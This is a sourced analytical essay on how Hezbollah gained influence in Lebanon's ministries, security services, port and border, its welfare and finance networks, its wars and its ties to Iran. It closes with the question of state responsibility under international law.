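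Atallah gives a related reason for Hezbollah to avoid taking too many ministries. Its own voters would hold it responsible if those ministries performed badly, and in 2018 it had promised them it would fight corruption, which is very hard to do in Lebanon. Levitt, in *Hezbollah Shadow Governance in Lebanon*, a critical study from the Washington Institute, argues that Hezbollah took credit for the work of its own ministries and escaped blame when the government as a whole failed to provide services.

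### Ministries, jobs and police

The evidence for what Hezbollah did inside the administration is weaker than the evidence for its votes and boycotts, which took place in public. Much of it comes from Khatib, who interviewed officials, soldiers and politicians in Lebanon between 2005 and 2020. Khatib checked their accounts against other sources but usually cites only the main source, often a single unnamed official. Other claims come from the US Treasury, which can impose sanctions without a trial and is part of a government that has long been hostile to Hezbollah.

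A ministry lets a party direct money to its supporters. Hezbollah's Hussein al-Hajj Hassan was minister of agriculture for several years until 2014. In 2011 the head of the farmers' syndicate, Antoine Howayek, accused him of distributing the benefits of a new programme selectively. Howayek named five farming areas that he said had been left out, all places where few Hezbollah supporters live. Howayek had an interest in the matter, but he made the complaint publicly and under his own name. The evidence is much weaker for a more serious allegation, that the minister sold Syrian fertilizer to Hezbollah agents for use in explosives. It comes from a leaked 2010 document by Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, whose writer qualified it with "allegedly".

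Hezbollah also had influence through directors-general, the senior civil servants who run the ministries. Each can spend some funds without the minister's signature, so a party with an ally in the post has access to money whoever the minister is. After US sanctions on Iran reduced Hezbollah's income from 2018, it reportedly persuaded Abdullah Ahmad, the director-general of the Ministry of Social Affairs, to cover part of the shortfall in its social services from the ministry's budget. Khatib, who identifies Ahmad as a member of Hezbollah, bases this account on a former employee of the ministry. The Lebanese newspaper Nida al-Watan investigated the same allegations in 2019.

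Recruitment gave Hezbollah influence at lower levels of the state. Quotas limit how many Shia can join the civil service, but a party can still affect which of them get in. Hezbollah coached Shia candidates for the entrance examinations, which is legal. According to one civil servant, it also pressed the examining board to lower the pass mark or leak the questions. Khatib cites no other evidence for the civil servant's claim.

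The municipal police in Beirut's southern suburbs are a clearer case of Hezbollah directing a state body. The local councils there belong to Hezbollah or, nominally, to Amal, and they run a joint force of about 1,000 officers whose salaries the state pays. Municipal employees told Khatib that Hezbollah directs the force through a liaison officer who works with the head of each municipality. The state therefore has formal authority over the police, meaning the legal right to decide what they do, while Hezbollah has effective authority, meaning the ability to decide this in practice.

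Hezbollah made money from public contracts, which its rivals often accepted. In 2014 the state reportedly paid $3 million to Sama, a company close to Hezbollah, so that public television could show the football World Cup. Sama owned the broadcasting rights, and no law required an open tender. The arrangement was repeated in 2018, when Sama held a conference in Beirut whose guests included a minister representing Saad Hariri and a deputy from his party.

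### The army, General Security and the liaison officers

Officers in the right posts could make Hezbollah's military work much easier. An army officer told Khatib that Hezbollah trained Shia candidates for the military academy and used its influence in government to secure particular appointments, especially in the southern suburbs, the south and the Beqaa Valley, where it had most of its forces. Many of the candidates rose to important positions while Syria controlled Lebanon. Khatib also says that Hezbollah had de facto control of military intelligence through the Shia officers there. Khatib offers little specific evidence for this much larger claim, and the officers' religion alone does not show that they obeyed Hezbollah.

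General Security issues Lebanon's passports and controls who enters and leaves the country. By convention, its director-general had been a Maronite. Khatib reports that Hezbollah successfully lobbied for a Shia to get the post, and that the agency came under Hezbollah's de facto oversight when Abbas Ibrahim took over in July 2011. The agency was valuable to Hezbollah because the movement's operatives had travelled abroad on false identity papers, and because the agency could warn it about foreign spies. The appointment is public record, but Khatib's account of what Hezbollah gained from it comes from one security officer.

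Hezbollah also had a Liaison and Coordination Unit, or Unit 927, which handled its relations with ministries, courts, security agencies and other parties. Wafiq Safa had led it since 1987. According to a security officer whom Khatib interviewed, the unit made monthly payments to state employees who helped it. When a shipment was due, a liaison officer told port or airport officials when to expect it, and they kept it out of the records. Most of them were paid with a share of the fees that customs and General Security collected. If this is accurate, part of the state's revenue paid officials to ignore its rules.

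A separate branch of Hezbollah, Unit 900, watched the state. It had agents in the army, the security services and the civil administration, and it also monitored banks, universities and the media.

The US Treasury's case against Safa supports part of this account. When the Treasury sanctioned him in 2019, it said that Hezbollah had routed certain shipments, including illegal drugs and weapons entering the port of Beirut, through him to avoid scrutiny. Levitt makes a similar charge, but he cites the same Treasury statement, so his charge is not independent evidence.

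### The port and the Syrian border

The port of Beirut was easy to exploit because almost nobody supervised it. A "transitional commission" that was neither public nor private had run it since 1993. The commission handled public money, but the finance ministry and the state's auditors could not inspect it. Its members had ties to the main parties, including Amal and later the Free Patriotic Movement.

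Many people cheated on customs duties at the port. In 2013, a customs officer told the newspaper Al Joumhouria that importers declared televisions as computer screens, which were exempt from duty, and paid a bribe. This cut the cost of one such import from $27,000 to $12,000. Another newspaper, Al Arab, cited unnamed sources who said that the state collected $800 million a year in customs revenue at the port instead of the $3 billion it was due, and that Hezbollah received some of the missing money. Khatib adds that other groups may have profited too, so the figure doesn't show how much Hezbollah earned.

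Khatib argues that Hezbollah used the port to move weapons, drugs and explosives more than the other parties did. A former port official said that Hezbollah controlled at least two warehouses, Hangars 9 and 12, which the state could not inspect. This raised suspicions after ammonium nitrate stored at the port exploded in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people. Hezbollah had used the same chemical in bombs before, which is a reason to investigate whether it was connected to this stock but does not establish that it was.

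Hezbollah was even stronger on the Syrian border, where Khatib says that by 2021 it had de facto authority along the entire length, moving fighters and weapons and smuggling goods. The smuggling depended partly on state subsidies, which made fuel and wheat cheaper in Lebanon than in Syria. A resident of the Beqaa told Khatib that people in the town of Anjar had stopped fuel trucks bound for Syria in 2020, and that the drivers produced papers the energy ministry had apparently authorized.

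Khatib puts Hezbollah's income from smuggled diesel at about $300 million a month, based mainly on an interview with a military officer. Khatib gives the Syrian price as 15,000 Lebanese pounds, or about $10 at the official exchange rate of the time, presumably for the usual 20-litre can. The income figure is hard to believe because, at that price, sales of $300 million would require 600 million litres of diesel a month, roughly 90 litres for every person in Lebanon. There is much better evidence for the smuggling itself than for the income from it.

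Hezbollah also shared the proceeds with its allies. According to a former civil servant, shops connected to the Free Patriotic Movement sold cheap goods smuggled in along Hezbollah's routes. Hezbollah helped the party open offices that provided social services, and Khatib credits these services with helping the party win more seats in 2018.

### What only an armed party could do

Much of what Hezbollah did in the ministries was ordinary Lebanese politics, as Khatib repeatedly acknowledges. Other parties also gave civil service jobs to supporters, took public contracts without tenders and used directors-general to reach state funds. In 2018 Hariri's party lobbied for the social affairs ministry, which handled foreign aid for refugees. In 2021 companies linked to several parties received licences to import Covid-19 vaccines. Khatib claims that Hezbollah did these things more systematically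 and with a longer-term plan, a difference of degree that is plausible for a disciplined party with a foreign patron.

Hezbollah did not need weapons to use its veto either. Any coalition with 11 ministers or 43 deputies could have used the same rules, and Aoun's unarmed party had more absent deputies than Hezbollah did in 2014. Hezbollah's weapons mattered more in winning the cabinet veto in 2008 than in using it afterwards.

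Hezbollah kept warehouses and border crossings closed to state inspectors for years, which no unarmed party could have done. Customs officers might ignore one shipment for a bribe, but a bribe does not stop the next government from sending soldiers to open the building. Hezbollah's rivals knew the danger of trying, because when the cabinet dismissed the head of security at Beirut airport in 2008, Hezbollah responded by seizing half the capital. Other parties could also place an ally in such a post, but they could not make it so dangerous to remove him.

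Hezbollah's weapons also protected its members from arrest. Before the tribunal issued its indictments in 2011, Nasrallah threatened to "cut off the hands" of anyone who tried to detain them. Levitt describes a later case, the killing of the Irish peacekeeper Sean Rooney in southern Lebanon in December 2022. A Lebanese military tribunal charged five Hezbollah members, but the authorities arrested only one and released him on bail within a year.

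Young argues that Hezbollah preferred to work through state institutions because constant intimidation would have united Lebanon's other communities against it. Threats also sometimes failed. Levitt says that Hezbollah officials threatened judges to obstruct the port investigation. The threats and the cabinet boycott delayed Bitar's work but did not remove him from the case.

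## What did welfare and finance networks do for Hezbollah's power?

Hezbollah runs a construction agency, clinics, schools, a fund for the families of dead fighters and a lending association. These are formally separate charities, so they can sign agreements with ministries and receive public grants. In March 2006 IRIN, then the United Nations' humanitarian news service, counted at least four hospitals, 12 clinics, 12 schools and two agricultural centres.

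Hezbollah's network grew in places the state had neglected. Poor Shia families moved from southern Lebanon to Beirut's southern suburbs from the 1960s, and public services there got worse during the civil war. *Hybrid Political Orders in Urban Settings* (Fesen 2023) describes how Hezbollah first helped the families of men who fought Israel and later offered schooling, health care and small loans more widely.

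### What each body does

Jihad al-Binaa (roughly "the struggle to build") repairs homes, works on roads and water supply, and trains farmers. It answers to Hezbollah's Executive Council, which manages the movement's civilian work. The Martyrs Foundation supports the families of fighters who died and has ambulances and medical equipment. The Islamic Health Society runs clinics and a civil defence service. The al-Mahdi schools teach the state curriculum and Hezbollah's religious and political outlook. Al-Qard al-Hassan ("the good loan") lends money without interest.

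Hezbollah's leaders have openly given a military reason for this work. Fesen quotes a 2008 book by Naim Qassem, who became the movement's leader in 2024: "The Resistance needs a rear support base, behind the front lines". A man who expects Hezbollah to look after his family if he dies has one less reason to avoid fighting. People in a village with a clinic and quick house repairs can also put up with more bombing before they turn against the fighters.

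### How public money reached them

Lebanon's cabinet can grant an association "public benefit" status by decree, on the social affairs ministry's recommendation. The association then pays no taxes, fees or customs duties, and the government and municipalities may give it money. According to Khatib, the Martyrs Foundation received its decree in August 1995 and Jihad al-Binaa in October 2000. Hezbollah had no ministers until 2005, so it got both decrees from cabinets it had stayed out of. Other parties' charities have the same privileges.

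The decree let Jihad al-Binaa import building materials duty-free. A former port official told Khatib that Hezbollah brought in other goods through the Supreme Islamic Shia Council, a state body that is also exempt from customs. Khatib says Hezbollah controls the council's membership.

Government ministries gave money and contracts to organisations linked to Hezbollah. In 2014 the agriculture ministry, then under a Hezbollah minister, signed an agreement for Hezbollah's Jihad al-Binaa to provide farming projects and training. Farmers in this public programme therefore dealt with Hezbollah's staff, and Hezbollah could take the credit. The social affairs ministry gave grants to charities, including al-Mabarrat, which Khatib says came under Hezbollah's control after its founder died. In the southern suburbs, the union of municipalities pooled local funds and foreign assistance, some of which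 supported Hezbollah's services.

Health ministry funding in effect subsidized the Martyrs Foundation's medicines, equipment and ambulances. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people worried that public hospitals could not cope, Hezbollah showed its ambulances to the press without mentioning that the state had helped to pay for them. Whenever the public credited Hezbollah with a service the ministry had supported, the ministry looked less useful and Hezbollah's services seemed more necessary.

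The decrees and the 2014 agreement are on the public record, but Khatib gives no total for the money involved. The most serious allegation, that Jihad al-Binaa secretly spent public funds on underground military facilities, rests on interviews with a former civil servant. The US Treasury did sanction Arch Consulting in 2020, a company that Jihad al-Binaa registered in 2005 and that Khatib says helped build up Hezbollah's technology.

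### Do services buy loyalty?

Hezbollah treats people's illnesses and pays their school fees, but that may not be why they support it. Melani Cammett, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied who gets such help from parties in all of Lebanon's main communities. *Partisan Activism and Access to Welfare in Lebanon* (2011) uses a national survey of 1,911 people, along with interviews with 175 welfare providers and other well-placed people and 135 people who had used social programmes.

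Cammett found that people who were active in a party and had shown commitment to it were more likely to receive aid. The more active they were, the more they tended to get, from food baskets to help with medical and school costs. This looks more like payment for service, or a way to keep the most useful people attached, than vote buying. A party trying to buy votes cheaply would aid undecided voters instead, since its activists will vote for it anyway.

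*Bricks and Mortar Clientelism* (2010), an earlier study by Cammett and Sukriti Issar, compared where Hezbollah and Saad Hariri's Future Movement put their welfare agencies. They mapped the sites against the religious make-up of each area and also drew on interviews. The Future Movement, a mainly Sunni party, was more willing to open agencies among other communities, while Hezbollah concentrated on heavily Shia areas. To explain the difference, they argued that a party that mainly wants votes has reason to spread its services widely, while one that also needs people to march, endure hardship or fight does better to look after a loyal core.

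Neither study shows that aid creates loyalty. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether people became activists because they received help or received help because they were already activists. Cammett's results fit both explanations, and both could be true of the same family at different times.

Fesen puts more weight on identity. Hezbollah describes its supporters as a "resistance society", in which resistance means opposing exclusion and injustice as well as Israeli occupation. Taking a loan or visiting a clinic then becomes part of belonging to a community that defends itself. Fesen's short essay draws on other researchers and on Hezbollah's statements, so it is better evidence of what the movement was trying to do than of whether residents were persuaded.

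A poll from autumn 2026 gives some idea of what supporters consider important. The Consultative Centre for Studies and Documentation, a Beirut institute close to Hezbollah, questioned 1,065 people in areas where Shia live. Al-Manar newspaper's *Poll shows Lebanon's Shia hold to resistance and reject normalization* (2026) reports that 62.3 percent named ending the Israeli occupation as their top priority, although about 80 percent expected their living conditions to worsen. When judging their own representatives, 32 percent put services and development first and 30 percent put their national role first. When judging other Shia political groups, 70 percent looked at their position on resisting Israel and only 15 percent at local development.

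The survey may overstate conviction, because the institute had an interest in finding it and people may prefer to give a principled answer. Even so, nearly a third openly put services first when judging their representatives. Conviction and services are also hard to separate, because Hezbollah's schools are a welfare service. Any survey would count a former pupil who supports the armed struggle on principle as a believer, even if the school helped form that belief.

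### A bank outside banking law

Al-Qard al-Hassan is more directly useful to Hezbollah than the clinics are. Besides lending money, it handles Hezbollah's payments to its members, according to L'Orient Today's *BDL ban on al-Qard al-Hassan*. It was founded in 1985 and registered as an association in 1987, with the interior ministry rather than the central bank. A borrower typically leaves gold jewellery as collateral or brings a guarantor, then repays the loan in instalments without interest. Nasrallah said in January 2021 that the association had lent $3.7 billion to 1.8 million people since its founding, or about $2,000 each, and that some 300,000 people had loans at the time. No banking regulator had checked these figures.

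Al-Qard al-Hassan never had the central bank's permission, which Lebanese law requires for banking. This became an advantage in 2019, when Lebanon's banking system collapsed and the licensed banks stopped people from withdrawing their dollars. Shabaro (2026), in *After the weapons*, reports that al-Qard al-Hassan expanded after the collapse, when millions of Lebanese had lost their trust in ordinary banks. It gained customers because the state had failed to protect depositors in the banks that the state supervised.

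The United States sanctioned the association al-Qard al-Hassan in 2007. That made it dangerous for banks to deal with the association openly, but it could still lend cash against gold. In July 2026 the United States and Gulf states jointly sanctioned five institutions and 16 people. The governments accused them of running parallel banking networks that had moved more than $500 million through bank accounts and front companies, according to Al Bilad's *A financial blow to Hezbollah* (2026). If the accusation is right, Hezbollah's finance network relied on licensed banks more than its legal position suggested.

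Israel bombed al-Qard al-Hassan branches in October 2024. Lebanon's central bank acted against the association for the first time in July 2025, when its governor, Karim Saeed, banned all licensed banks and financial companies from dealing with it, directly or indirectly (Banque du Liban, *Preventive measures to protect the financial and economic sector in Lebanon*, 2025). Violators could lose their licences or have their assets frozen. Saeed cited the risk that foreign banks would stop working with Lebanese ones, and Lebanon's place on an international watch list for money laundering. Earlier that month, the US Treasury had sanctioned a related company, Tashilat, and seven senior officials (The National, 2025).

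The ban cut the association off from the banks but did not close it, because the central bank's order applied only to institutions it had licensed. The central bank later called on the relevant ministries to deal with unlicensed bodies under sanctions, according to *Lebanon’s Central Bank Shifts Responsibility for ‘al-Qard al-Hassan' to the State*, an article on the website of Kataeb, a Christian party opposed to Hezbollah. The bank made this statement hours after the finance minister had said it was trying to address the problem.

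In June 2026 the justice minister, Adel Nassar, asked the public prosecutor to investigate al-Qard al-Hassan, which still had about 30 branches, according to Al Bilad's *Hezbollah's al-Qard al-Hassan referred to the prosecutor* (2026). By October, fifteen months after the central bank's ban, the authorities had still not decided whether to shut the association down. A court case had begun, and the interior ministry was waiting for its outcome, according to Libnanews' *Al Qard Al Hassan devant la justice* (2026).

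Some of the resistance came from Hezbollah's own constituency. In July 2026 the movement reportedly tried to open a new branch near Tyre, in the south, but gave up after residents warned that it could attract an Israeli strike. This account comes from an Israeli news site (Ben Ari, 2026, *'A ticking time bomb'*), so it needs some caution. But the residents' reasoning makes sense, since a cheap loan is of little use to people who expect the branch to be bombed.

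By then the pressure was affecting Hezbollah's spending. Ynet's *Not just missiles* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Israel had attacked banks, money changers and petrol stations, while the United States pressed the Lebanese government to block the routes by which cash arrived. Al Bayan's *How did Assad's fall dry up Hezbollah's funding?* (2026) adds from the same reporting that Hezbollah had cut welfare to keep paying its fighters. *Can Hezbollah's shadow financial network survive fresh US sanctions?* (Houssari, 2026) puts their reported pay at $500 to $700 a month in cash, against a minimum wage of $312. Houssari describes a network that uses gold and cash from Africa to avoid banks, and that experts still consider resilient. The cuts suggest that Hezbollah treats welfare as important but puts its army first when money is short.

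### Who paid after the wars?

Hezbollah's reputation for rebuilding comes largely from its work after the 2006 war with Israel. Within days of the ceasefire, it began giving families who had lost their homes $12,000 in cash for furniture and a year's rent. In 2007 Jihad al-Binaa created Waad ("promise"), an agency that rebuilt the destroyed parts of the southern suburbs by 2012. Many owners signed their state compensation over to Waad, which added Hezbollah's money and managed the work. Qatar and other Gulf states paid for much of the rebuilding in the south. Hezbollah earned credit for organizing a reconstruction that others had helped to finance, much as it did with the ambulances.

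The 2006 war also cost much less than the recent ones. The government put direct damage at $2.8 billion and that year's lost output and income at $2.2 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah promises $14,000 to displaced families as mistrust for group grows*. Alagha cites a UN estimate of $15 billion, three times that total, so the cost of that war is disputed. Naharnet's *Hezbollah announces aid for displaced in Lebanon, despite pressures* (2026) reports that the two wars since 2023 could cost more than $27 billion and that they damaged or destroyed over 290,000 homes. It also reports that the prime minister, Nawaf Salam, said the state cannot afford to rebuild the south.

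Hezbollah announced $77 million in aid in December 2024, after the first of these wars. In June 2025 the World Bank approved a $250 million loan to Lebanon to clear rubble and repair public infrastructure, not private homes. After the second war, which Hezbollah entered in March 2026, people waited months for any offer of compensation. In July neither the state nor Hezbollah had a way to start paying, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hezbollah Cash Crunch Stalls Lebanon War Compensation* (2026).

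On 13 October 2026 Ali Daamoush, head of Hezbollah's Executive Council, promised $14,000 to each eligible family in Beirut and its southern suburbs and $12,000 to those elsewhere. In both cases $8,000 was for furniture and the rest was for rent. Families with a second home were not eligible, and the others would receive the money in four instalments over a year. Mroue (2026), in *Hezbollah to compensate owners of homes destroyed in Lebanon*, reports that Daamoush accused the state of failing in its duty to the displaced, though Hezbollah had brought Lebanon into the war. The first payments began in the Nabatieh area on 2 November, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah begins distributing aid to those displaced by war* (2026).

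Daamoush did not say how many families would benefit. *Hezbollah outlines financial aid plan for Lebanese with destroyed homes* (Gebeily and Bassam, 2026) cites two people who said that Iran had sent $200 million for the displaced, though the United States doubted that Iran could do so. If all $200 million went to these grants, it would cover between 14,000 and 17,000 families. That sum is less than one percent of the estimated cost of the two wars. Outside Beirut, the grant was $12,000, the same amount Hezbollah had given twenty years earlier, but this time nobody had offered to pay for the houses.

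### What happened to support?

In May 2025, between the two wars, lists backed by Hezbollah and Amal won municipal elections across most Shia areas. Many village councils had no rival candidates, so the results are better evidence of the two parties' organization than of their popularity.

Polls taken after the 2026 war contradict each other. Statistics Lebanon interviewed 800 Shia adults in September, and the Consultative Centre's results appeared in early November.

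| | Statistics Lebanon | Consultative Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 800 Shia adults | 1,065 residents of Shia areas |
| Hezbollah's weapons should go to, or remain only with, the state | 66.4% | No more than 4% |
| Hezbollah should keep its weapons | About a third | 84%, while the threat lasts |
| Who should decide on war and peace | The state alone: 71.1% | Hezbollah alone: 53.5%; jointly with the state: 37.6% |

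Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. Wording may explain part of them, since people who want the state to hold the weapons one day might still want Hezbollah to keep them "while the threat lasts". In *Study by the International Research Centre* (2026), Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, reported that an even higher share of Shia participants, 95.7 percent, wanted the movement to keep its arms as long as the state was incapable. People may also answer differently depending on who they think is asking. Statistics Lebanon has no known tie to Hezbollah, which makes its figures somewhat easier to trust, but neither poll can be taken as exact on this subject.

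In the Statistics Lebanon poll, 42.1 percent expressed disappointment, anger or concern about Hezbollah's leadership and conduct, and fewer than 6 percent wanted to keep the community's present political leaders, according to IsraelInfo's *Lebanese Shiites are turning away from Hezbollah*. Yet 37.1 percent had a high level of trust in Hezbollah and another 22.4 percent had some. Hezbollah had not yet announced any housing aid for that year's war, so the promise of a new grant cannot explain their trust. At least a quarter of those surveyed must have both trusted Hezbollah and wanted it to give its weapons to the state, since 59.5 percent held the first view and 66.4 percent held the second.

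## Who answered for Hezbollah's foreign policy and its wars?

Lebanon's constitution requires two thirds of the cabinet to approve decisions on war and peace. No cabinet voted for the Hezbollah raid that set off the 2006 war with Israel, for the group's intervention in Syria's civil war, or for the attacks on Israel it began on 8 October 2023.

### The raid of July 2006

At about nine in the morning on 12 July 2006, Hezbollah fired rockets at Israeli positions near the border. Its fighters crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and took two others to Lebanon. More Israelis died when a tank and a platoon entered Lebanon to recover the captives. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of UN peacekeeping, gave this account two days later and said eight Israeli soldiers had been killed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Escalating Crisis Between Israel, Lebanon* (2006).

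The Lebanese cabinet, which included two Hezbollah ministers, met the same day and declared that it had not known of the operation, was not responsible for it and did not endorse it. The Permanent Mission of Lebanon to the United Nations (2006) sent this statement and an offer to negotiate to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 13 July 2006*. The government had already asked UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon, to broker a ceasefire, but Israel wanted its soldiers back first.

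Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected the distinction between Hezbollah and the state. He called the raid "the action of a sovereign state" and pointed out that Hezbollah was a member of the government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Olmert: This was an act of war*. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Gillerman (2006), also blamed the Lebanese government, along with Iran and Syria, but he complained in *Identical letters dated 12 July 2006* that Lebanon "has not exercised jurisdiction over its own territory for many years". These charges are hard to reconcile, because a government with no control over its border may be guilty of neglect but can hardly have ordered a raid across it.

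On the fourth day of bombing, Prime Minister Siniora insisted in his *PM address to the Lebanese People* (2006) that only the government could decide on war and peace. He said Lebanon could not recover if its government was "the last to know and the first to be held accountable".

The 33-day war killed 1,191 people in Lebanon and drove more than 900,000 from their homes, according to the Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on Lebanon* (2006). The Lebanese government counted 30,000 damaged or destroyed homes, 109 damaged bridges and 78 seriously affected health facilities. In Israel, Hezbollah's attacks killed 43 civilians and displaced 300,000 people. The commission found no sign that the Lebanese army had actively joined the fighting, yet Israel bombed its barracks, its coastal radar and a military airport. The commission called Hezbollah's raid illegal, but judged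 that Israel's response to a border incident had quickly become "a general attack against the entire Lebanese territory".

After the ceasefire, Nasrallah said in a television interview that he would not have ordered the capture if he had known it would lead to such a war. He held no public office, so neither parliament nor the cabinet could dismiss him for the mistake.

### Syria and October 2023

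When Syrians rose against Bashar al-Assad in 2011, the Lebanese government adopted a policy of staying out, which it called "dissociation". In June 2012 the country's leading politicians, including Hezbollah's, endorsed the same principle in the Baabda Declaration. By May 2013 Hezbollah was fighting openly for Assad in Syria, and that month Nasrallah promised his followers victory. President Suleiman urged the movement to bring its fighters home but could not force it to.

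Hezbollah presented its intervention in Syria as a defence of Lebanon against Sunni jihadists. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hezbollah's Hybrid Model Under Strain* explains that Hezbollah also had a military interest in Assad's survival, because Syria was a vital corridor for Iranian arms shipments. Other Lebanese also suffered the consequences. Meier describes unprecedented tension between Sunnis and Shia. Suicide bombers struck Beirut's southern suburbs, and from 2014 jihadists attacked along the eastern border.

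According to Meier, those attacks let Hezbollah reappear as a national saviour, and in the summer of 2017 it worked with the Lebanese army to drive the jihadists from the border region. Critics could answer that Hezbollah took credit for removing a danger it had helped attract. That is only partly fair, since the Syrian war might well have spilled into Lebanon anyway.

On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked southern Israel, Hezbollah began firing on Israeli positions almost daily in support of Hamas. Levitt stresses that it consulted neither the government nor the public, few of whom wanted a war. Lebanon had no president and only a caretaker cabinet under Najib Mikati, who said he was trying to keep the country out of the conflict. Residents fled both sides of the border, and in September 2024 Israel escalated the exchange into a full war. The way Israel fought also harmed civilians,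 and in December 2026 the UN accused it of likely crimes against humanity in Lebanon, according to Arab News' *UN slams likely Israeli 'crimes against humanity' in Lebanon* (2026).

The weakness of caretaker governments does not explain this. Lebanon had a caretaker government in May 2013 and October 2023, but the outcome was the same in July 2006, when the cabinet had full powers and included Hezbollah ministers.

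Hezbollah has also intervened in Lebanon's diplomacy without starting a war. In the summer of 2022, while Lebanon was negotiating its maritime border with Israel, Hezbollah threatened a rig in Israel's Karish gas field and sent three drones towards it. Levitt counts this as interference in the talks. The two states still reached an agreement that October, and Hezbollah could claim that it had strengthened Lebanon's bargaining position.

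### Does Hezbollah obey Iran?

Most figures for Iran's support come from governments that oppose both Iran and Hezbollah. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council in July 2006 that Iran was giving Hezbollah $100 million a year. In 2018 American officials put the figure at $700 million. In late 2025 the US Treasury said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had transferred more than $1 billion to Hezbollah since January, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Treasury later said that one method was to have couriers carry cash on commercial flights between Iran, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Smuggling Network for Qods Force and Hizballah* (2026).

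The Irregular Warfare Initiative holds that economic troubles had forced Iran to cut its funding for Hezbollah, which is hard to reconcile with the reported billion dollars in less than a year. Outsiders cannot verify either claim. Hezbollah's dependence on Iran is not in doubt, because Nasrallah boasted at a rally in June 2016 that the movement relied entirely on Iran for its budget, salaries, arms and rockets. Estimates of the arsenal are even rougher, ranging before the 2024 war from about 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles.

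The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran's Global Terrorist Proxy Network* lists both Hezbollah and the Iraqi militia Kata'eb Hezbollah as Iran's "terrorist proxies". The Century Foundation's researchers count only Kata'eb Hezbollah as a proxy. There is evidence of close Iranian supervision of Hezbollah in *Lebanon and Hezbollah in the wake of empire*, an article in Links, a socialist journal with little sympathy for Washington. The article describes members of the Qods Force, the Revolutionary Guards' foreign arm, as living in Lebanon and overseeing a broad range of Hezbollah's activities.

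The wars are poor evidence for either view, because in most of them Iran and Hezbollah wanted the same thing. Both needed Assad to survive, so Hezbollah would probably have fought in Syria whether it was following Iran's orders or protecting its own supply line. A case in which their interests differed would be a better test, and MEES, an energy newsletter, found a small one in Nasrallah's 2016 speech. Iran was trying to persuade foreign governments that it would act against terrorist financing, while its closest ally was publicly announcing that Iran paid for Hezbollah's rockets. The speech shows that Hezbollah could embarrass Iran, but it doesn't show that Hezbollah would defy Iran over a war.

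Hezbollah's entry into the war of March 2026 suggests less independence from Iran. It fired on Israel and joined a regional war centred on Iran while Lebanon's government was pursuing diplomacy and the movement had barely recovered from its last defeat. The Lebanese lawyer Elghossain called it "a war of servility disguised as solidarity". Hezbollah's leaders may still have believed that they could not survive Iran's defeat. The record fits a movement that makes its own choices in Lebanese politics but has much less freedom when Iran itself is in danger. In 2024 the Arab Barometer, a regional polling project, had already found that Shia trust in Hezbollah had declined and that people thought it put Iranian interests before Lebanese welfare.

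### When do a group's acts count as the state's?

Lawyers approach the question of who is answerable through the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of existing law. A state is responsible for a wrongful act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The rules that matter most for an armed group are these:

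| Article | A group's or person's conduct counts as the state's if |
|---|---|
| 4 | They are an organ of the state, at any level |
| 5 | The law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, and they are acting in that role |
| 8 | They are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
| 9 | They exercise governmental authority because officials are absent or failing to act, in circumstances that call for it |
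| 10 | They are an insurrectional movement that becomes the new government |
| 11 | The state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own |

Article 4 applies to state offices, not to parties. When a health minister from Hezbollah signs a contract, Lebanon has signed it. But a Hezbollah commander who orders a raid is not using a state office, and his party's cabinet seats do not give him one. Olmert left this distinction out of his argument in 2006.

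The UN commission of inquiry considered whether Lebanon was a party to the war and decided that it was, partly because Israel had attacked and blockaded the country. Its statement that Hezbollah "integrates and participates in the constitutional organs of the State" seems to support Olmert, but the commission was addressing this separate question. Opinio Juris' *Israel, Hezbollah, and Lebanon* (2024) classifies the later fighting between Israel and Hezbollah as a conflict between a state and an armed group, because the Lebanese state does not supervise or help plan Hezbollah's military activity. This classification affects captured fighters, who can claim prisoner-of-war status only in a war between states.

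Article 5 poses a harder problem for Lebanon. The "army, people, resistance" formula covered defending the country, which is a core government task. If the formula amounted to legal empowerment, Article 7 would make Lebanon responsible even when Hezbollah exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. Lebanon's best answer is that a ministerial statement is not a law, and that the formula never named Hezbollah. The vagueness that Khatib criticizes also helps to protect the state from liability.

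Under Article 8, a state's responsibility depends on whether it directs the fighters. The International Law Commission's commentary, reproduced by the human rights institute IHRDA, requires a "real link" between the group and the machinery of the state. Hezbollah's fighters take no orders from the Lebanese cabinet, so Lebanon does not meet this test. Iran could meet it, but supplying money and weapons is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because nobody had proved that US officials effectively controlled the operations concerned. Whether Hezbollah obeys Tehran therefore affects whether Iran is legally responsible for its attacks.

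Some lawyers have considered whether Article 9 makes Hezbollah's conduct attributable to Lebanon. Tom Ruys concluded that in 2006 Hezbollah was policing and defending parts of the south because the state had failed to. Jennifer Maddocks, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, accepts this in Articles of War's *Article 9 and the Attribution of Armed Groups' Attacks* (2024), but denies that the circumstances called for Hezbollah's attacks on Israel. The drafters of Article 9 had in mind people who keep an airport running during a revolution, or citizens who take up arms against an invader. Hezbollah initiated its attacks, and in her view they served its own aims and perhaps Iran's. She adds that if the attacks did count as Lebanon's, Israel could claim self-defence against the Lebanese state as well as the group.

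If Hezbollah overthrew and replaced the government, Article 10 would make the state responsible for what the movement had done before it took power. The commission's commentary makes an exception for opposition fighters who join a government as part of a peace settlement, a situation much closer to Hezbollah's.

That leaves Article 11, which covers conduct that a state adopts as its own. The cabinet disowned the 2006 raid within hours. President Lahoud praised the "National Resistance fighters" four days after the ceasefire, but praising fighters for resisting an invasion is different from accepting the raid that provoked it as an act of state.

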